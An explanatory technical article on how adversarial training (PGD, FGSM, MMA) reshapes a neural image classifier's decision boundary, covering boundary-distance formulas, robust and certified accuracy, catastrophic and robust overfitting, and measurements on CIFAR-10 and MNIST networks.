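# How adversarial training changes a neural classifier's decision boundary, and what that does to tests of the classifier

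## Decision boundaries, adversarial examples and what it means to verify a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "plane" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a function made of many layers of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. Such a network can classify ordinary test images well and still fail on images that someone has changed too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training, one of the main remedies, trains the network on such images, made afresh at each step. This moves the decision boundary, the surface at which the prediction changes from one class to another. Several ways of checking a classifier depend on where this boundary lies, so adversarial training also affects those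 checks.

The weakness is older than modern neural networks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates early known attacks of this kind to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek, showed that altered messages could get past the linear classifiers used in spam filters. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found an effective way to compute such alterations for neural networks. They followed the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output most. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples".

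### Class scores and the surface where they tie

The network receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That is 3,072 numbers, so each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Software usually scales the numbers to lie between 0 and 1. For an input x, the network computes one score per class, f_1(x), f_2(x) and so on, and predicts the class with the highest score.

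The difference between a classifier's scores for two classes, i and j, is F_ij(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x). It is positive where i outscores j, negative where j outscores i, and zero where they tie. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between the two classes as the set of inputs where this difference is zero. With more than two classes, a third class may outscore both i and j, and a tie between them then changes no prediction. The decision boundary proper therefore contains only the inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, impose the same condition when they search for what they call flip points.

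The boundary has one dimension fewer than the space around it, as a line does in a plane. The shortest path from an input to the boundary meets it at a right angle, as *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) derives for ordinary straight-line length. Which path is shortest depends on how changes to the input are measured, and the literature mostly uses two measures, or norms. If δ is the list of changes to the input's individual numbers, the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the size of the largest single change. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 (eight steps on the usual 255-step colour scale) gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Changing one colour value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms.

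The boundary distance of an input is the size, in a chosen norm, of the smallest change that moves it to the decision boundary. The distance depends on the norm, so it is hard to interpret unless the norm is stated.

### The distance for a linear classifier

For a two-class linear classifier, the distance from an input to the boundary can be found with one line of algebra. The classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and adds an offset, which gives w·x + b. It predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative, so the boundary is the flat surface where w·x + b = 0.

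To reach that surface, a change δ has to cancel the score, so w·δ must equal −(w·x + b). How much cancelling can a change of given size do? Under ℓ2, the size of w·δ never exceeds ‖w‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that limit when δ points along w. Under ℓ∞, every number may move by up to ‖δ‖∞, and the most effective change moves all of them by the full amount, each in the direction that its weight's sign dictates. The limit is then ‖w‖₁ times ‖δ‖∞, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Dividing gives the two distances:

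ℓ2 boundary distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

ℓ∞ boundary distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses these formulas to construct an attack, and *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives a short proof that also covers other norms. Neither formula restricts pixel values to between 0 and 1.

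With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1), the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. The ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is 5/5 = 1 and the ℓ∞ distance is 5/7, about 0.71. The choice of norm hardly matters in two dimensions, but it matters a great deal in 3,072. If all 3,072 weights have the same size, ‖w‖₁ is about 55 times ‖w‖₂, so the ℓ∞ distance is about 1/55 of the ℓ2 distance. It is so much shorter because thousands of tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the score.

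With more than two classes, we repeat the calculation for each class other than the predicted one. We subtract that class's weights from the predicted class's weights, then use the formula to find the distance to the boundary between the two classes. The smallest of these distances is the distance to the classifier's decision boundary.

### Why a deep network has no such formula

Many image classifiers use the ReLU, an operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no ReLU in the network switches between these two cases, the whole network is a linear function plus an offset. Croce and colleagues therefore describe a ReLU network as dividing the input space into flat-sided regions, each with its own w and b.

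An input has a computable distance to the boundary implied by the local w and b, and another to the nearest wall of its region. If the boundary is closer than the wall, the linear formula is exact for the whole network. If the wall is closer, the formula fails because other weights apply beyond it, and the method can guarantee only that the prediction holds as far as the wall. Standard training leaves the regions so small that this guarantee covers only very small changes to the input. When Croce and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed the walls outward, they could compute the exact distance to the boundary for up to 99% of test points on some datasets.

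One could in principle examine the regions one by one, but there are far too many. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026), a tutorial, presents Guido Montúfar's result that the possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. For a network with two inputs and twenty units per layer, each extra layer multiplies Montúfar's bound by (20/2)², or 100.

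A method that avoids the count is unlikely to exist for networks in general. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, credit Katz and colleagues with proving that verifying the robustness of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can therefore solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Weng and colleagues add a result for the ℓ1 norm, which measures a change to the input by the sum of its absolute values. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to approximate the smallest adversarial change within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved that finding an input with a prescribed output remains NP-complete even when the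 network has four neurons per layer and its input is a single number between 0 and 1. These are worst-case results, so particular networks can still be easy to verify, such as those Croce and colleagues trained with their penalty.

Otherwise, the distance to the boundary has to be estimated. DeepFool treats the network as linear at the current point, steps to where the boundary would be, and repeats until the prediction changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this greedy procedure may not find the smallest change. Stopping after a single linear estimate is riskier. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared such estimates with boundary points found by numerical search, in a 12-layer network that separates ships from planes using 200 numbers per image. The linear estimate was too short by a factor of about two very near the boundary, and by as much as twenty or more farther away. Searching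 along the estimated direction until the scores tied worked much better, giving distances that averaged 1.06 times those from the numerical search. The numerical search can itself miss the nearest point, so the true errors of the linear estimate may be somewhat smaller, although several optimisers almost always arrived at the same place. These results also come from one small network with smooth units in place of ReLUs, and the factor of twenty may not hold for others.

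If a search of this kind ends at an actual boundary point, it never underestimates the distance to the boundary, because the nearest boundary point is at least as close as the one it found.

### Three measures of accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a limit called the perturbation budget (ε), so that the classifier gets it wrong. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also uses. This budget assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the true class, so any change of prediction away from the correct class is an error. The norm only approximates how noticeable the change would be to a person.

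Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack (a search for adversarial examples) and a stated budget. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that no change within the budget alters the correct prediction.

If the classifier gets an input right and the input's boundary distance is greater than ε, no allowed change can reach the boundary, so the prediction stands. If the distance is smaller than ε, an allowed change can reach the boundary with some of the budget left, and going slightly further almost always gives a wrong prediction. An input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure at any budget, whatever its boundary distance. With a perfect attack, robust accuracy at budget ε is therefore the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right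 and whose boundary distance exceeds ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write this as a formula in which each test input contributes 1 if the smallest change that causes an error is larger than ε, and 0 otherwise. Setting ε to zero gives the clean accuracy.

Suppose a network classifies eight of ten test images correctly, and those eight lie at ℓ∞ distances of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.09 from the boundary. Clean accuracy is 80%. A perfect attack limited to perturbations of 8/255, or about 0.031, would leave four images correctly classified, so true robust accuracy is 40%. A real attack might miss the nearest boundary point of the image at 0.03 and find only one at 0.035, which would raise measured robust accuracy to 50%. A proof method can instead underestimate robustness. If it can establish a distance of only 0.025 for the image at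 0.04 but certifies the three farther images, certified accuracy is 30%, even though the image at 0.04 is also safe.

The true share of inputs on which a classifier is robust lies between the share that proofs certify and the share that attacks fail to break. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) state this as an interval in *Cascading Robustness Verification* and show how wide it can be for a small network that reads handwritten digits. Attacks failed to break 48% of the inputs, while one proof method certified 22% and two in combination certified 36%. That leaves 12% for which nobody knows whether an adversarial example exists.

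All of this holds for one budget at a time. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change gives the result for every budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that this only requires sorting the inputs by the distance found and varying the threshold. The resulting curves for two models can cross, so the model that is more robust at one budget may be less robust at another. Scionis and colleagues found that changing the ℓ2 budget from its usual value moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by five or more places in the ranking.

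### Three questions under one word

Researchers use "verify" for at least three different jobs, and a classifier can do well on one of them and badly on another.

For each test input, attacks search for a harmful change within the budget, and proofs try to rule one out. This is what computer scientists usually mean by neural network verification.

To study how a model behaves where its prediction changes, testers generate boundary inputs, which are deliberately placed on or near the decision boundary. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) introduces Mimicry, a tool that starts from an input, targets the class with the second-highest score, and uses an image generator to blend towards that class until it finds a boundary input. This input may be far from the original in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance, and the search need not keep within a perturbation budget.

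A fingerprint tests whether a model is the one it is said to be. It is a set of inputs whose predicted labels the checker knows for the genuine model and compares with those of the model in question. In *VerIDeep* (2018), the checker is a customer who has uploaded a model to a cloud provider and wants to detect any difference between that model and the one being served, so the fingerprint needs inputs whose predicted labels change when the weights change slightly. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026), the checker is an owner who suspects theft. The owner has to tolerate some differences, and counts the other model as a copy once the share of matching labels reaches a threshold. In both cases, matching labels don't show whether the model is robust, and a proof that the uploaded model is robust doesn't help the customer if the provider is running a different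 one.

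## How training on adversarial examples moves the boundary

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Standard training lowers the average loss on the original training images, while adversarial training lowers the average loss on the highest-loss version of each image that the perturbation budget allows.

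### The min-max objective and the PGD loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the weights, L the loss, x an input and y its correct class. The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the change δ raising the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. If the loss is low for every allowed δ, the input's boundary distance is greater than ε.

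Computing the inner maximum exactly is too slow for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it for each training image with projected gradient descent (PGD).

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Keep only the sign of each component, and move every colour value by a fixed step α in the direction of its sign.
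3. If a colour value has moved more than ε from where it was in the original image, return it to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the final point, and update the weights as in standard training.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y))), where Π is the projection. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2 on the 0–255 colour scale. An original colour value of 120 can therefore range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 127, then to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. For MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have values between 0 and 1, they used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3, which is much larger relative to the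 scale.

In the first results, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The adversarially trained MNIST network scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. An MNIST network of the same design with standard training scored 99.2% on unaltered digits and 6.4% under a one-step attack.

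PGD may stop at a point where the loss is far below its maximum. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that an isolated higher maximum could exist.

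The weight update is the other weak point, because it treats the attacked image as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which attack is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies this for smooth functions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that its conditions fail for networks with ReLUs, and relied on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. In *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, Bungert and Schmitt (2026) add that the theorem needs a single worst point within the budget, which they consider too strong an assumption for most real situations. The support for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

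### A linear example

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show how the boundary moves. Its weights are w = (1, 5), with no offset, and its training set is one example, x = (1, 0.2), whose correct class is positive (y = +1). The score is 1 × 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the prediction is correct. The formula in the previous section gives an ℓ∞ boundary distance of 2/6, or about 0.33.

With a budget of ε = 0.5, the worst attack lowers both inputs by 0.5, which gives (0.5, −0.3). The score there is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and the prediction is wrong. In general, the worst-case score of a linear classifier is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁. The loss falls as this score rises, so each training step moves the weight w_i in proportion to

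y·x_i − ε·sign(w_i)

For the first weight this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and for the second it is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the first weight grows and the second shrinks. Standard training on the same example would move the weights in proportion to (1, 0.2), so both would grow. Adversarial training shrinks the second weight because its input, 0.2, is smaller than the budget of 0.5. An attacker can therefore reverse that input's sign, and any weight on it does more harm than good in the worst case.

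When the weights reach about (2.5, 4.1), the boundary distance equals the budget of 0.5 and the attack only just fails. Training continues past this point because a higher worst-case score still lowers the loss. Eventually the second weight reaches zero and stays near it, because if it became negative, the sign in the formula would flip and training would push it back up. The boundary depends only on the ratio of the weights, so we can take w = (1, 0). The boundary distance is now 1, and the worst-case score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

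The boundary rotated from the line x₁ + 5x₂ = 0 to the line x₁ = 0. No other line through the origin is farther from this example in the ℓ∞ norm. Standard training would also have rotated the boundary, but towards a line about 0.87 from the example. For weights of this size, the ordinary score fell from 2 to 1 as the boundary moved away from the example, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a more distant boundary.

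### A penalty on the length of the boundary

For two classes and boundaries of any shape, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, found an exact description of what adversarial training minimises. Their classifier is any division of the input space into two regions, and their loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The adversarial risk is the probability that some allowed change leads to an error. It splits into two parts:

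adversarial risk = ordinary risk + ε · Per_ε

The ordinary risk is the share of inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. The other term, ε · Per_ε, is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. In the earlier example with ten images, the classifier got two wrong and four more lay within 8/255 of the boundary, so the adversarial risk is 20% + 40% = 60%.

Per_ε is called a perimeter because, when the data fill the space smoothly, it is roughly the length of the boundary weighted by the density of the data along it. (In more than two dimensions, "length" means surface area.) The inputs within ε of the boundary form a thin strip whose share of the data is roughly ε times this weighted length, and Per_ε is that share divided by ε. Adversarial training can therefore lower the risk by shortening the boundary or by moving it to where data are sparse. For ℓ2 budgets, Bungert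 and colleagues also proved that at least one of the best classifiers has a boundary without corners, even when a jagged one would otherwise fit the data better.

This seems to conflict with an illustration by Mądry and colleagues, in which a straight line separates two groups of points, but only a winding boundary can separate the squares that show each point's perturbation budget. They concluded that robust classification needs larger networks. In their experiments, small networks that classified well after standard training predicted the same class for every input after PGD training. The two accounts are consistent because the perimeter measures how much data lies near the boundary. Even a long boundary winding between the squares has zero penalty if no training input lies within ε of it.

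The theory is most precise for small budgets. When several classifiers tie for the lowest ordinary risk, adversarial training selects the one with the smallest weighted perimeter as the budget shrinks to zero, according to *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022). In *Adversarial Classification*, Garcia Trillos and Murray derived an equation for how the boundary moves as the budget grows from zero. In two or more dimensions, this motion resembles mean curvature flow, in which each point of a surface moves at a speed equal to the surface's curvature there. Bumps flatten and small islands shrink. In evenly spread two-dimensional data, a circular island of radius r disappears at time r²/2.

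Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, made the link rigorous for a modified form of training. Their scheme starts from a classifier with the lowest ordinary risk and retrains it repeatedly. Each round penalises the perimeter and also any departure from the previous classifier, and the penalty for a departure grows with distance from the old boundary. As the budget shrinks, the sequence of boundaries approaches a weighted mean curvature flow, with velocity

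V = H − ∇log ρ · ν

where H is the mean curvature, ρ the density of the data and ν the direction pointing into the region. The first term straightens the boundary and the second pushes it towards sparser data. The proof holds until the flow first breaks down, for instance when an island vanishes or a narrow neck pinches off. The flatter boundaries that Paiton and colleagues measured after adversarial training agree with this account, though a trained image classifier is a long way from the conditions of the proof.

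The perimeter formula assumes two classes, an unrestricted choice of regions and an attack that always finds the worst change. Bungert and Schmitt list later extensions to more classes and other losses. A deep network still differs from this setting because its layers limit the boundaries it can form, training may not find the best of them, and PGD can miss the worst change. The curvature result also requires a positive density of data everywhere in the region under study, but photographs occupy almost none of pixel space.

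In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) close part of this gap. They call the earlier setting unrealistic and study two-layer ReLU networks trained on finite data with a penalty on large weights. As the data and the network grow and the budget and the weight penalty shrink at matching rates, the best networks approach a classifier with the lowest ordinary risk. Among such classifiers, training favours one with a low sum of a complexity measure and the average gradient size. For ℓ∞ budgets, that size is the gradient's ℓ1 norm. For a linear classifier, this is ‖w‖₁, the term that drove the second weight to zero in the example above. In a two-dimensional experiment, standard training gave a boundary that oscillated to fit the training points, while adversarial training gave a shorter one with stretches parallel to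 the axes. The theorem concerns the best network in the limit of a vanishing budget, so it doesn't settle what PGD training does to a deep network at 8/255.

### Why a fixed budget leaves some inputs behind

In the linear example, training moved the boundary outward even though the budget initially exceeded the boundary distance. A network's boundary may not move outward in this case, and *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) showed that an update at a fixed ε can even bring it closer.

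An adversarial training update can lower the margin loss at the largest allowed change, as intended, and still move the boundary closer to the input. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score, so it is zero at the boundary. Suppose that, for changes of size δ along a single direction, the margin loss is δ − 0.3, and that the largest allowed size is ε = 0.5. The boundary distance is then 0.3, and the margin loss at δ = ε is 0.2. If an update changes the margin loss to 0.5δ − 0.1, the loss at δ = ε falls to 0.15, but the boundary distance also falls, from 0.3 to 0.2.

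Ding and colleagues proved how an update that lowers the worst margin loss within the perturbation budget ε affects an input's distance from the decision boundary. If ε equals that distance, the update cannot reduce it. If ε is smaller, the update raises a lower bound on the distance. If ε is larger, the update raises only an upper bound, and the distance itself may increase or decrease.

Their alternative, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, gives each input its own budget. For every training input that the network classifies correctly, the method runs PGD, then searches along the line from the input through the result for the point where the two highest scores tie. This point approximates the nearest point on the boundary. If its distance from the input is below a cap, d_max, the method trains on it, which pushes the boundary outward there. The method trains as usual on inputs that the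 network gets wrong. It also stores each distance as the starting budget for that input's next search. Ding and colleagues had to mix in the loss on unaltered inputs, because without it the loss became so flat around each input that PGD found poor boundary points.

One study tracked the ℓ2 boundary distances of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, using an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. After PGD training with a fixed budget of ε = 2.5, 37.8% of the images still had distances below 0.05, while others had moved beyond 2.5. After MMA training, which adapts the budget to each image up to a cap of 3.0, the share below 0.05 was 20.4%. The attack can miss smaller changes, so the true shares may be higher. The fixed budget seems to have left more of the hard images almost on the boundary while giving extra distance to easy ones.

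Their tests with ℓ∞ attacks show what this does to accuracy on new images:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| PGD, ε = 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
| PGD, ε = 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| PGD, ε raised gradually to 24/255 | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% |
| MMA, cap of 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% |

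With a fixed budget ε of 24/255, the network did little better than guessing among ten classes. Raising the budget gradually over 50 epochs (passes through the training data) avoided this failure. The theory would suggest this result, since a small early budget is less likely to exceed the boundary distances. At 8/255, MMA training gained less than one percentage point over PGD training at the same budget, and TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, did better than both with 52.9%. MMA training helps mostly at larger budgets, where it kept much of the robustness of PGD training at 16/255 without the large loss of clean accuracy.

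### Catastrophic overfitting

A seven-step attack needs seven gradient computations before each weight update, which makes training several times slower. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is faster because it takes only one step, of size ε, along the sign of the gradient. If the classifier is linear, that step from (1, 0.2) reaches the worst point, (0.5, −0.3), exactly, but for a neural network FGSM works only as long as the loss is close to linear within ε of the input.

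Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at large budgets had no robustness to PGD. In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter revived FGSM training as "fast adversarial training" by adding a random start, but a sudden failure known as catastrophic overfitting appeared in longer runs. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) tracked one such run on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*. In the 71st of 200 epochs, within a few hundred weight updates, accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack began to collapse while accuracy under FGSM rose.

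The table compares the finished networks on test images. PGD-50 is a 50-step attack with ten random starts, and AutoAttack is a group of strong attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in 2020.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |
| Fast adversarial training | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
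| Kim and colleagues' method, three check points | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |

After fast adversarial training, the network classified attacked images better than unaltered ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a distorted decision boundary. Along the line from an image to its FGSM version, the prediction is right at both ends but wrong somewhere in between, so the line crosses the boundary twice. Training measures the loss only at the far end, where it is low. PGD takes smaller steps and can stop between the crossings, where the prediction is wrong.

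To measure the distortion, they took the images that the network classified correctly at both ends of the line and tested 100 points along each line. In fast adversarial training, the share of these images with a misclassified point in between began to grow at the 22nd epoch, when accuracy under PGD first dropped. Both recovered for a while before the final collapse. In multi-step training, the share stayed at zero throughout. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) confirmed with a separate measurement that unaltered inputs lie much nearer the boundary after the collapse. The perimeter formula doesn't apply to fast adversarial training, because one point per image isn't enough to determine whether the boundary passes within ε of the image.

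Kim and colleagues therefore proposed testing a few evenly spaced points along the FGSM direction and training on the nearest one that the network gets wrong. This prevented the collapse and took little extra time, although accuracy under AutoAttack was still about seven points lower than with seven-step PGD training. The size of the change had to be chosen separately for each image, because fast adversarial training still collapsed when they used the average size for every image.

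Two more recent papers offer explanations for why the network ends up in this state. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network output a particular class. The paper proposes that the network learns to identify the class from the FGSM change itself, which would explain why attacked images are easier to classify than unaltered ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to weights drifting in a direction that the training objective doesn't reflect. In its FGSM run, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, with no consistent warning in the training logs. The two explanations are compatible because the first concerns what the network learns and the second how its weights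 reach that state.

*SORA* (2026) groups the many proposed fixes by approach, including methods that add random noise and methods that adapt the step size. Noise alone is unreliable, as the collapse in Kim and colleagues' run with random starts shows. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) combined random starts and a smoothness penalty with a modified single step, and reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with 1.42 times the compute of plain FGSM training. When the ordinary FGSM step replaced the modified one, one of three runs collapsed despite the random starts and the penalty. Single-step training can therefore produce robust networks, but they have to be tested with a multi-step attack, because accuracy under FGSM is highest in the runs that have failed.

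### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training avoids that collapse but has a problem that develops more slowly. Late in training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. Rice and colleagues drew attention to this in 2020. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports their finding that the decline begins shortly after the first reduction of the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). During the decline, the share of images that are correctly classified and more than ε from the boundary grows for training images and shrinks for new ones.

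The perimeter formula makes robust overfitting less surprising. With a finite training set, the penalty counts only training images near the boundary, and a flexible network can bend the boundary around those images without keeping it away from others. A larger budget requires more bending. Consistent with this, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that in CIFAR-10 training runs at budgets from 2/255 to 8/255, robust overfitting was mild at the smallest budget and more severe at larger ones.

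Researchers haven't agreed on a single cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* looks for it in the features the network uses for each class. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reviews other work that points to memorisation of training examples that are hard to make robust, and to solutions at which small changes in the weights raise the loss sharply. Another possible cause is a shortage of data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites proofs that robust learning can require far more labelled examples than standard learning, even for simple kinds of data. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* addresses the same concern with a training method that guards against both altered inputs and the sampling error in a finite training set.

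The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on images held out from training. Averaging the weights over many updates also helps. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, both are only partial solutions, and robust overfitting remains a central failure of adversarial training in 2026. Early stopping needs held-out images because accuracy under a PGD attack on the training images keeps rising during robust overfitting. Attacking the training images would be enough to detect catastrophic overfitting.

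## What measurements show about the boundary after adversarial training

If the theory carries over to real networks, adversarial training should leave the boundary farther from the data and less sharply bent near it. Paiton and colleagues tested both predictions. They compared two ResNet-50s (a common 50-layer network design for images), one with standard training and one with adversarial training. The adversarial budget was 0.5, evidently in the ℓ2 norm, since an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 would let an attack turn any image uniformly grey. They started from 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that both networks classify correctly.

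### Distance to the nearest boundary

Around each image, Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest change that makes the prediction wrong while keeping every colour value between 0 and 1. They then looked for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then for one at right angles to both, and went on until they had 50 directions. Each search minimises

1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖₂

where L is the loss for the correct class. The first term shrinks as the network becomes more confidently wrong, the second favours short changes, and the program tunes κ to balance them. As with DeepFool, the resulting distances are upper bounds.

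The table gives the results for the first direction, which is the shortest change found. Paiton and colleagues report only accuracies, but dividing each one by the network's clean accuracy gives a whole number of images out of 100. The accuracies therefore appear to be counts from the 100 images, scaled down to account for test images the network misclassifies even without the change.

| Largest ℓ2 change allowed | Standard training: images still correct | Accuracy | Adversarial training: images still correct | Accuracy |
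|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95.3% | 100 | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 54 | 51.4% | 95 | 86.3% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.9% | 88 | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 72 | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 40 | 36.3% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 3 | 2.7% |

The median boundary distance was between 0.1 and 0.25 after standard training and between 0.5 and 1 after adversarial training. Distances therefore grew, although one sentence in the paper's abstract could suggest that they shrink. With only 100 images, a count such as 72 could be off by about nine either way, but that is far too little to close the gap between the two networks.

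An older paper, *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018), reports similar distances. It used an attack by Carlini and Wagner to search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and compared networks with standard training to networks with PGD training at ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. With PGD training, the average change needed, converted to ℓ2 length, rose from 0.18 to 0.83 on CIFAR-10 but only from 2.05 to 2.46 on MNIST.

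In the standard network, each of the first ten directions found by Paiton and colleagues' search reached the boundary within a length of 0.5, the budget used in adversarial training, for every image. In the adversarially trained network, the first direction did so for 28 images, the second for 7 and the tenth for 4. Most of the images that were still vulnerable at that length were therefore vulnerable along only one of the ten directions, which a single distance per image can't show. The other directions still led to the boundary, but over longer distances. At a length of 2, the tenth direction reached it for 81 images.

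In both networks, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random directions between the ones they had found, and the boundary was usually not much farther away there. They take this as evidence against two older ideas: that adversarial examples are isolated points, and that adversarial examples come from sharp spikes in the boundary. A second pair of networks, which used the larger WideResNet-70-16 design, behaved in much the same way. After adversarial training, the boundary was somewhat farther away in the larger design than in the smaller one, but the training method affected the distance far more than the design did.

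In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool after each training epoch to estimate the distance from 1,000 images to the decision boundary. With standard training, the average distance jumped in the first epoch and then shrank, even after the error rates had almost stopped changing. They observed this on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. This is the opposite of what happens with a linear classifier, whose boundary moves away from the data during standard training, as in the example with two inputs.

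Mickisch and colleagues then trained networks of the same designs, replacing half of each batch with PGD examples. The average distance to the boundary stayed high. It declined slightly on Fashion-MNIST and rose slightly on MNIST, where the final ℓ2 distance was nearly twice that after standard training. Small network size therefore can't explain why the distance shrank under standard training. They give no results for adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

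Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. The boundary kept moving closer to them even during adversarial training, probably because reducing the loss on a misclassified image tends to move the boundary towards it, so that the image ends up on the correct side. Averaging the distance over all images therefore understates how far the boundary has moved away from correctly classified ones.

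### Distance in random and chosen directions

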